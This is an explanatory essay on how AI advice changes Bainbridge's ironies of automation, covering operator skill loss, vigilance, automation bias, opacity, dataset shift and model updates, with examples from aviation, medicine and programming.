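# How AI Advice Changes the Ironies of Automation: Opacity, Biased Advice and Judging Reliability

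## Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An irony of automation is a case where automating a task has the opposite effect to the one its designers intended, such as making work harder for the person left in charge. The phrase comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper in a control-engineering journal. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, and took some examples from aircraft flight decks. Her paper remains one of the most cited works in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

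Bainbridge's paper is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI systems now serve as decision support, giving people advice or an assessment but leaving the decision to them. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to such systems and that AI adds five more ironies. Bainbridge had already asked whether a person can notice and correct a machine's mistakes, and she was fairly pessimistic about this for machines far simpler than today's.

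### The work left for the operator

Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Her paper's central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its human operator's contribution may be.

Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove them from the system. This approach has two problems. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Bainbridge admitted that figures were scarce, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret. Second, designers can automate only what they know how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and perhaps very little support in doing them.

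In a plant of that period, normal running and shut-down might be automatic, while start-up and the handling of abnormal conditions stayed manual. The operator of the automatic part had to monitor the system and, when it wasn't working properly, call someone more experienced or take over himself. Bainbridge argues that this seemingly lighter job requires abilities that people keep only by running the plant by hand.

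### Taking over

An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge illustrated manual skill with a step change, the routine job of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has been watching an automated process may have become a beginner again. He has to wait to see the effect of each adjustment, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudgement. Correcting his own errors adds to his workload. Something is probably already wrong when he takes over, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

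Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) provide a partial test in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. Only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off, yet the group's instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact. Their thinking skills had deteriorated more. Without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steps through the planned route, the pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. They strayed too far from the assigned altitude on five of 32 assignments, by more than 4,600 feet on average. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the researchers disabled the warnings without telling them.

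The sample is small, and with no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, the study cannot show how much skill loss the automation itself caused. Still, it suggests that Bainbridge was more right about cognitive skills than about manual ones. The researchers asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time with full automation, against about 7% when they flew by hand from basic instruments. The frequency of mind-wandering under automation was associated with performance on the cognitive tasks, so retaining cognitive skills may depend on staying engaged while the automation works.

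Bainbridge had expected the cognitive loss. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and her example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators, and she worried that the new systems relied on skills the next generation would never acquire.

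Later writers would say that such an operator lacks a good mental model, meaning a working idea of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do. Someone who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster thinks of the thermostat as a kind of tap, which lets out more heat the further it is turned. This model is usually wrong, since most thermostats only switch the heating on and off. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) defined mental models as what people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain what it is doing and predict its future states. They conceded that this is uncomfortably close to a definition of knowledge in general.

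Rouse and Morris also described a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens that bears directly on Bainbridge's worry. Some people learned a system by controlling it manually and others by monitoring its automatic control. When both groups then monitored the system, those with manual training did clearly better, even though they could no longer feel the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two kinds of training had produced different mental models. If they are right, plant staff trained only by monitoring will be worse at it than staff trained by manual control.

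An operator needs to know what the plant is doing now as well as how it behaves in general. Bainbridge observed that operators carry in their heads the results of their own predictions and decisions about the process, and that they need time to build up this knowledge. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

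He lacks what is now called situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver with situation awareness sees the lorry ahead braking, realises that the gap is closing and expects the car in the next lane to block the way out. Endsley explains that mental models support situation awareness by directing attention to relevant information and by helping people put it together and predict what will happen next. People who only supervise a system tend to lose situation awareness. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

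### Watching a quiet display

Bainbridge saw two problems with asking the operator only to watch and to call the supervisor if anything looks wrong. The first is that the supervisor will be out of practice as well. The second is that people cannot sustain the watching. Citing experiments on vigilance, or sustained attention, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities was "humanly impossible".

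The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces the experiments to a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers searching for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as their watch went on, despite thorough training and good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a moving pointer for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later studies found the same pattern, with most of the decline occurring within the first 20 to 35 minutes.

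A loss of 10% does not make monitoring impossible. The decline also does not always appear. In several experiments with complex displays of six to 36 signal sources, people watched for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, monitoring three displays at once made the decline worse. The half hour is better read as the time by which most of the decline has occurred than as a limit on human attention.

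Bainbridge's view has some support, however, because people detect fewer signals when signals are rare, and laboratory signals are not very rare. The classic curves reprinted in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, come from tests with about 30 signals an hour. An operator who waits months for a fault probably has a harder task than any of Mackworth's subjects did.

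Mackworth also found that urging people to be attentive had no effect, while a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or even remove the decline. Researchers still dispute what declines. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or sometimes stop looking altogether. Under any of these explanations, telling the night shift to concentrate will achieve very little.

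Bainbridge proposed leaving the monitoring to an automatic alarm with a sound signal. But someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### The impossible task

Bainbridge thought that monitoring would fail even if an operator could stay alert indefinitely.

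The plant has a computer because the computer does the job better than the operator. If its designers can fully specify the decisions, it makes them faster than a person could, takes more dimensions into account and applies the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge from a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not adequate to these decisions, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept or reject them. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

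A computer might heat a batch of chemicals along a curve it has calculated from twenty measurements, while the operator thinks the batch is getting too hot. He should step in if he is right, but doing so will spoil the batch if he is wrong. He cannot rely on his own sense of what is too hot to tell whether he is right, because that is the judgement the computer replaced.

The argument assumes that the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is inadequate. But companies also automate to save money or time, and then human judgement may be adequate, only slower. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. A passenger who couldn't plan an efficient route can still see that the proposed one ends in a river. And an operator sometimes has information that the computer lacks, such as a smell of burning. Checking the computer's decisions becomes impossible when the person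 can't do the job, recognise a good result or notice anything that the computer misses.

Bainbridge proposed a solution herself. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria that the person can follow, at a pace the person can keep up with, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement began.

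### Hidden failures and computer advice

Her other main demand was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A sudden breakdown is fairly easy to spot, but a good automatic controller can "camouflage" a slow one by compensating for it. If a tank springs a small leak, the controller lets in more liquid, and the displayed level stays normal until the inlet valve is fully open. The level then drops, and the controller can't correct it. Engineers had listed graceful degradation, the ability to get worse gradually, among the advantages of people over machines, but Bainbridge did not want computers to imitate it.

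Bainbridge warned that staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert would only teach them to distrust the system. She preferred to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, to give them practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

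The last part of the paper, on computers that help people decide, is the closest to present-day decision support. A computer might advise an operator on what is causing a problem, which problem matters most, what could be done or how to do it. Bainbridge argued that a person who follows advice reacts more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who works out the sequence of actions himself. He also gets no practice in being "intelligent", so advice erodes skill much as full automation does. She cited one study in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. In another, an autopilot improved performance in a busy cockpit simulator but not in a simple control task, which suggested to her that computer aid is best used when workload is high.

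Bainbridge wrote less about operators who accept the advice without checking it. Psychologists later called this automation bias, which means relying on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or miss a problem that the system did not flag. A writer does both by accepting a spelling checker's wrong correction and then overlooking "form" typed for "from" because the checker did not underline it.

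In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in a simulated flying task with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. The students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

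These were students doing several tasks at once, and trained crews might do better. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it, but the aid made them worse at catching its errors. They do not seem to have trusted it blindly, because they estimated that its instructions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. Yet when it contradicted gauges they knew to be right, they usually followed it.

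## What changes when the automation gives advice

Skitka chose in advance which events the students' aid would miss and which instructions it would get wrong. The maker of an ordinary alarm can also work out which cases it will miss, because somebody wrote its rule. Most current AI systems are built with machine learning instead. Engineers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its own settings until its output fits them. Without a written rule to check, nobody can list the cases the program will get wrong.

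Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, based *Ironies of artificial intelligence* on this difference. She kept Bainbridge's warnings, reasoning that a new way of producing automated behaviour does not restore the supervisor's lost skill or situation awareness. Machine learning adds two difficulties. One is opacity, which means people cannot tell what a system bases its output on or where it will fail. The other is change, since a system that learns may behave differently next year.

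### Endsley's five ironies

Endsley's first irony is that AI is still not that intelligent. She wrote that ChatGPT's answers could be inaccurate and that it made things up when it lacked information. AlphaGo could outperform people at Go, but a board game has none of the novel situations that arise in flying or driving. Learned systems also had no model of cause and effect, which a decision-maker needs to predict what an action will do. Endsley concluded that AI will not take over whole jobs, so people will have to work with it and make up for its faults. Her other four ironies are reasons to doubt that people can make up for those faults.

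The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people understand it. A learned system has no distinct rules for them to study, and often even its developers don't know which features of a situation it uses. Users have to build a mental model from experience, and they often get it wrong. If the system keeps learning, a mental model that was once right may become wrong, and the user may not notice.

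Endsley also argued that the more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings. People can manage an imperfect system by watching it closely when it is likely to struggle and acting cautiously when they feel they have lost track, but they are bad at knowing when they have. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own estimate of it. In a study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both may be accurate, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and let their attention drift at others. A driver who doesn't notice their attention drifting won't know when to pay more attention.

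The fourth irony concerns bias, by which Endsley meant any systematic error that comes from the training examples, including errors that appear when people use a system outside the conditions it was trained for. She claimed that the more intelligent the AI, the less able people are to find its limits and biases and to decide when to use it. Developers may not know what biases their examples introduced, and users, who are mostly different people, know even less. The advice also affects the judgement that is supposed to check it. People anchor on a recommendation, meaning that it pulls their later judgement towards it, and then look for evidence with it in mind. They then err in the same direction as the machine. Some biases are easy to notice, such as an image generator usually drawing a doctor as a man, but in an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*,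 Endsley argued that bias gets harder to recognise as systems get more advanced.

Endsley's last irony is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the less people can judge its trustworthiness. People normally decide how far to believe something from its source, how recent it is and whether other information contradicts it. A chatbot obscures these cues by blending many sources, good and bad, into a paragraph with an even, confident tone. Endsley cited a test from January 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics. She expected the filtering to improve but thought readers would still lack the cues.

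### Three systems for one clinical task

An invented case helps show which of these problems are new. A hospital wants help deciding which patients with a cough have pneumonia. It could use an alarm that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below 92%. It could use an image classifier, a program trained on thousands of labelled chest X-rays that estimates the probability of pneumonia from each new X-ray. Or it could use a language model, an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. The language model reads the patient's notes, test results and X-ray, recommends a treatment and explains why.

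| | Fixed alarm | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can know the rule | Anyone who reads the manual | Nobody in full, though the developers know the training images | Nobody in full, and the hospital may know little about the training data |
| What a failure looks like | No sound for a pneumonia patient whose oxygen stays at 94% | A low probability for a patient who has pneumonia, perhaps because this hospital's X-ray machine is unlike those in the training set | A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis, or the right diagnosis with a drug the patient is allergic to |
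| Whether it changes after release | Only if staff reset the threshold | If the maker retrains it or lets it learn from new cases | Whenever the company replaces the model |
| What the user sees | A number and a sound | A probability, perhaps with part of the image highlighted | A recommendation with reasons |

The alarm is probably the worst of the three at finding pneumonia, because many things lower a patient's oxygen and early pneumonia may not lower it much. But a nurse who knows the threshold can tell before the shift begins which patients the alarm will miss, and can check on them.

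The classifier may be right far more often, but a doctor can't predict which X-rays it will get wrong. She at least gets a single number that she can compare with her own reading. The hospital can also count how many of the patients scored at 90% had pneumonia.

The language model gives the doctor reasons that she can check against the notes, so she may spot the allergy. Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that the operator could follow, and a written explanation seems to meet that requirement. However, a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached the recommendation. The doctor also has more to check, because a language model can make more kinds of mistakes than giving a number that is too high or too low.

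Bainbridge's operator could not keep up with the computer, but an engineer with enough time could trace what it had done, because its designers had specified its decisions. Even the developers of the two learned systems cannot fully trace what those systems do. This new opacity undermines Bainbridge's remedy, because the systems' rules were learned, and a designer can't simply swap in more readable ones. In some cases the difference is one of degree. As Endsley acknowledges, pilots already met "automation surprises" in conventionally programmed flight systems whose logic was too complex for them to follow.

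Persuasive prose is also new, since the process computers of 1983 did not write arguments for their advice. The other claims largely apply to older automation too. Endsley says that people compensate badly for all automation, and AI only makes this worse by working well in more situations. Anchoring also occurs without machine learning. A doctor who hears the oxygen alarm may fix on pneumonia and overlook a blood clot in the lung, and the aid that misled Skitka's students was not a learned system.

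### The older ironies in programming and writing

The problems Bainbridge described also affect people who use AI in offices, where the usual result is wasted time. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) compared user studies of systems that produce text, code or images with decades of research on automation. They say their work differs from Endsley's because it covers only generative AI and examines specific difficulties that users reported. Most of their evidence concerns programmers using early versions of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types.

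Simkute and colleagues trace lost productivity to four causes, beginning with the move from producing work to evaluating it. In one experiment they describe, programmers with Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Checking and repairing code they had not written used up the time Copilot saved. In another study, one user couldn't immediately see an error and felt they would have understood the code better if they had written it themselves. Bainbridge's operators had the same trouble when they took over a process they had not been running.

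AI also changes how people work. Some programmers wrote detailed comments only to give Copilot more context, then spent time deleting them. Suggestions interrupt people too. A programmer with five years' experience in the language Haskell knew what to write, but stopped to see whether Copilot's suggestion was better.

The last cause, which Simkute and colleagues call task-complexity polarisation, is that automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An autopilot relieves the crew on a straight flight, when they have little to do, but may need reprogramming during the landing, when they are already busy. Copilot was similarly good at short, repetitive code, but programmers still had to break a hard problem into pieces small enough for it to handle, and its longer suggestions were more likely to contain subtle bugs.

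These studies are old for this field, and better models have probably removed some of the losses. In a pilot experiment, METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people do better with either model than alone. But it suggests that the time people gain or lose depends heavily on the model.

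A better model should reduce the time people spend repairing bad code. It won't necessarily reduce the time they spend evaluating code, because it can also produce much more of it.

### Is AI still not that intelligent?

An extreme case of this came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

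Endsley had written that ChatGPT was "only capable of rephrasing the information in its underlying database". This can't be true of Claude, because no database contained a proof. It was a loose description even in 2023, since a language model generates text that may be new, using a very large set of numbers learned in training, rather than looking up stored passages. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), from the same special issue on Bainbridge as Endsley's paper, already noted that the newest general models did well on tasks they hadn't been explicitly trained for.

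*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of guided work, and that one number theorist recognized in it most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A defender of Endsley could reply that an expert guided Claude, and the proof indeed does not show what Claude can do alone. But human mathematicians also build on earlier number theory, and we don't usually call their proofs rephrasing.

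Other parts of Endsley's case have held up better, including her claims that an intelligent system must recognise the limits of its own abilities and that learned systems reason poorly about causes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It wrongly attributed the missing answers to what those models could do and presented this as a key finding, without catching the mistake.

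*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar experience with a newer model. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in work that he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was dull, and some confident readings of poems didn't account for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't catch any of them itself. These are one user's impressions, and Mollick admits that some of the faults are matters of taste.

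Performance is also hard to predict from general measures of ability. Hong (2026) repeated the Epoch test on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra topped the index and set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming.

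The list of things AI cannot do is shrinking fast. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI work on real freelance projects with a professional's. They judged the best system's work at least as good on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and on 15.8% with Fable 5. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

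AI in late 2026 is therefore uneven, rather than "not that intelligent." Endsley's practical conclusion, that people will have to work with AI and correct it, still holds for most of the work in these tests, but the chart-making task shows that it won't hold for every task.

### Whether the other ironies depend on the first

Three of Endsley's other four claims get stronger as AI becomes more capable, and the one about language depends on how naturally a system writes. None of the four depends on AI being unintelligent, so AI's progress since 2023 has not weakened them. They do assume that AI still makes some errors, and that those errors are rare and hard to predict.

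Suppose a doctor reads 20 AI recommendations a day. If one in 20 is wrong, she gets about one wrong recommendation a day and may soon notice that the system does badly with, say, very old patients. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she gets one about every 100 working days, and the next error may be of a different kind. She then has too few examples to learn from, and after months of correct advice she has little reason to keep checking.

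Rare errors would do less harm if people could predict them. The oxygen alarm misses many patients, but the nurse knows which ones. Language models' errors may be getting harder to predict. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts), which makes them harder to describe. A doctor can learn to check that every reference exists, but it's much less clear what to check when each sentence is true and the emphasis is wrong.

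The ironies also arise only when the person has no better way to check the advice. Mathematicians can rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody yet understands it in full and, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is short. The Lean and Mathlib communities then used two independent tools to confirm that this was the statement Alpöge had proved, and ran the proof through several separate checking programs. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. None of this requires a person to follow Claude's reasoning, so its opacity matters much less. A doctor has no such program for checking a diagnosis of pneumonia. She may learn whether it was right from how the patient responds to treatment, but only after she has acted on it.

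Endsley's claims are about how well people correct AI, not how much harm results. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and the doctor catches half of the errors, one patient in 40 gets the wrong treatment. If one in 2,000 is wrong and she catches none, one patient in 2,000 does. The second system is 50 times safer, provided that its errors are no more serious. But they might be more serious. Endsley cites the psychologist Chris Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can lead to more catastrophic results when something unusual happens.

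## Opacity: limits that users and developers cannot see

A doctor can guard against a rare, serious error only if she has some idea of when to expect one, and opacity makes that difficult. Opacity covers four different problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

### Four kinds of opacity

Sometimes a system is opaque because its design is secret. A bank may know exactly how its credit-scoring formula works but refuse to publish it. A court could end this kind of opacity by ordering the bank to hand over the formula.

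Sometimes the design is available but too technical for the user to understand. Jenna Burrell called this "opacity as technical illiteracy" (cited in Wood and Rebera, 2026, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*). A nurse given a heart monitor's source code would understand the monitor no better, but an engineer could explain it to her.

A learned system may have no readable rules for an engineer to explain. According to Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, experts then cannot explain either how the training examples produced the system's settings or why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. The settings can change substantially if the program sees the same examples in a different order. Wood and Rebera add that an expert could in principle follow some of these systems, but would need so long that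 a retrained version would replace the system before the expert finished reviewing it.

The last kind of opacity arises when people do not know which cases a system can handle. They can reduce it by testing how the system behaves, without looking inside. Looking inside may not even help, because a company could publish every setting of a learned model and still nobody could tell from those settings which X-rays it will get wrong.

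### Hidden workings, known failures

Suppose a company sells a hospital a pneumonia classifier but won't explain how it works, and its own engineers couldn't fully explain it either. The hospital tests it on 50,000 of its own X-rays and finds that it is right 99% of the time, except on patients with a metal implant near the lung, where it is right only 60% of the time. A doctor can then follow the classifier for most patients and rely on her own reading when there is an implant. Knowing which parts of the image the classifier uses would add little to that decision.

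Few people who use calculators could explain how the circuits work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they behave as expected.

So the unknown boundary matters most to someone deciding whether to follow advice. Some philosophers defend a similar view, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in accepting a reliable system's output whether or not she understands it. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the system is more reliable, and that the answer may differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with one disease. This is a good objection to trusting a single accuracy figure, but a weaker one to the hospital's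 test, which broke the figure down by type of patient.

More seriously, the hospital can find only the failures it thought to look for. If the classifier also struggles with patients X-rayed lying down, and nobody recorded their position, the 99% figure hides those errors. Someone who can read a system's rule can predict failures that have never happened, as the nurse could with the oxygen alarm. Without a readable rule, people have to find the system's limits case by case. The system's workings therefore matter directly to the developer, who has to repair the fault, and indirectly to the doctor.

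### What users learn from errors

Most users have no such test results and build their mental model from experience. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game in which players and an AI called Marvin sorted boxes into defective and sound ones. Marvin recommended an answer, the player accepted or rejected it, and the game showed the result. Marvin's errors followed a pattern in the boxes' visible features. For example, it might fail on every blue square. Players learned the pattern more easily when it involved few features and had no random exceptions.

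People learn less from experience when errors are rare. If each case independently has the same chance *p* of an error, the first error comes on average at case 1/*p*.

| Error rate | First error, on average | Chance of no error in the first 50 cases | Fifth error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10th case | 0.5% | 50th case |
| 2% | 50th case | 36% | 250th case |
| 0.5% | 200th case | 78% | 1,000th case |

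The table includes the fifth error because one error rarely reveals a pattern. If a classifier misreads the X-ray of an elderly woman with a pacemaker, the cause might be her age, the pacemaker or neither. Five errors may reveal the cause if they have something in common. But if the errors of the 0.5% system are spread evenly over ten unrelated kinds of case, the user sees an error of each kind about once in 2,000 cases.

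These numbers also assume that the user notices every error. Someone who notices half of them waits twice as long.

People learn slowly even with perfect feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, confirms that participants found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. They still revised their beliefs at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. For example, if a user's confidence is based on ten cases, nine of them correct, one more error should lower her estimate from 90% to about 82%, but at half the rate it falls only to 86%.

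Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher than another's at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between the two tasks. A person may therefore trust a chatbot's train times partly because it was good at correcting punctuation.

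It is less clear how much attention people pay to which tasks an AI gets wrong. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept its success rate, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, so the bids fell much less than the value did. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have affected their bids. Failures on easy diagrams, which a person would seldom get wrong, did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Participants may have roughly counted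 the failures without inferring much from which diagrams they occurred on, but the bids do not measure whether they could have predicted the next failure.

### Faults that show only on unfamiliar cases

The hidden biases that Endsley describes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* often arise because training corrects a program's mistakes only on the examples it includes. A program trained only on adults' chest X-rays is never corrected on a child's. It will usually still produce a probability for a child, and that number looks no different from the ones it produces for adults.

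Skewed training data can teach a program to rely on a misleading clue. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image, the program may learn to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia. This works well until the hospital starts using the portable machine for everyone.

Developers can miss such faults because they often test a system on images held back from the same collection, which has the same gaps. Imagine a test set of 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are of children. A classifier that is right on 97% of the adults and 50% of the children scores 96.5% overall, which may satisfy its developers. At a children's hospital, the same classifier would be right only about half the time, no better than chance.

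A system can also encounter unfamiliar cases without being moved to a new site. Hatherley describes several causes of this problem, known as dataset shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information arrives in a different format. Richer people may move into a poor district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many worried people to get tested for a rare condition. In each case the system stays the same, but a doctor's experience with it becomes a worse guide to its reliability.

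### When an update breaks the mental model

Developers usually deal with dataset shift by retraining the system, but this can change where it makes errors without users knowing. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that a 95% accurate system can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the system on them.

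They tested the idea in their box-sorting game. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves for no reward. The game's AI, Marvin, was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would just break even. After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. These players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If Marvin began failing on boxes it used to get right, they did worse than players who had no update, until they learned the new pattern.

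Bansal and colleagues measure this disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, including 70 of the original 80. The score is 70/80, or 87.5%. The new version corrects 15 of the old errors but gets ten cases wrong that the old version got right. A user who hears only that accuracy rose by five points will not expect these new errors.

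The game was artificial, with errors that followed a neat rule, but recent language models also lose correct answers in updates. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of four model families grade how well passages answered search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1 did, yet 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. The figure was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, an update that lowered accuracy on these instructions. (The paper describes these as shares of the older version's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy scores only as shares of all grades.)

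Users would be safer if something marked the answers that an update had made wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a warning sign in six updates of small open models. Average accuracy rose in all six, but the new models got some questions wrong that the old ones had got right. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one model switched from the accepted answer, the blue whale, to the howler monkey. No single signal worked across tasks and updates. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was lower for a broken answer than for an intact one 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. Users usually don't know which questions those are. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to 59% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

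Neither of these papers tested people, but *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research that found users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

Hatherley calls the resulting difficulty update opacity, meaning that experts cannot say why the new version answers differently from the old one on the same input. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two patients a month apart and get two different diagnoses, with no way to tell whether the second reflects an improvement or a new fault. Hatherley argues that this differs from a human expert changing their mind, because a colleague can be asked why. That argument is weaker for language models than for older classifiers, because language models also give reasons on request, though those reasons may not be true.

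### Findings that a model leaves out

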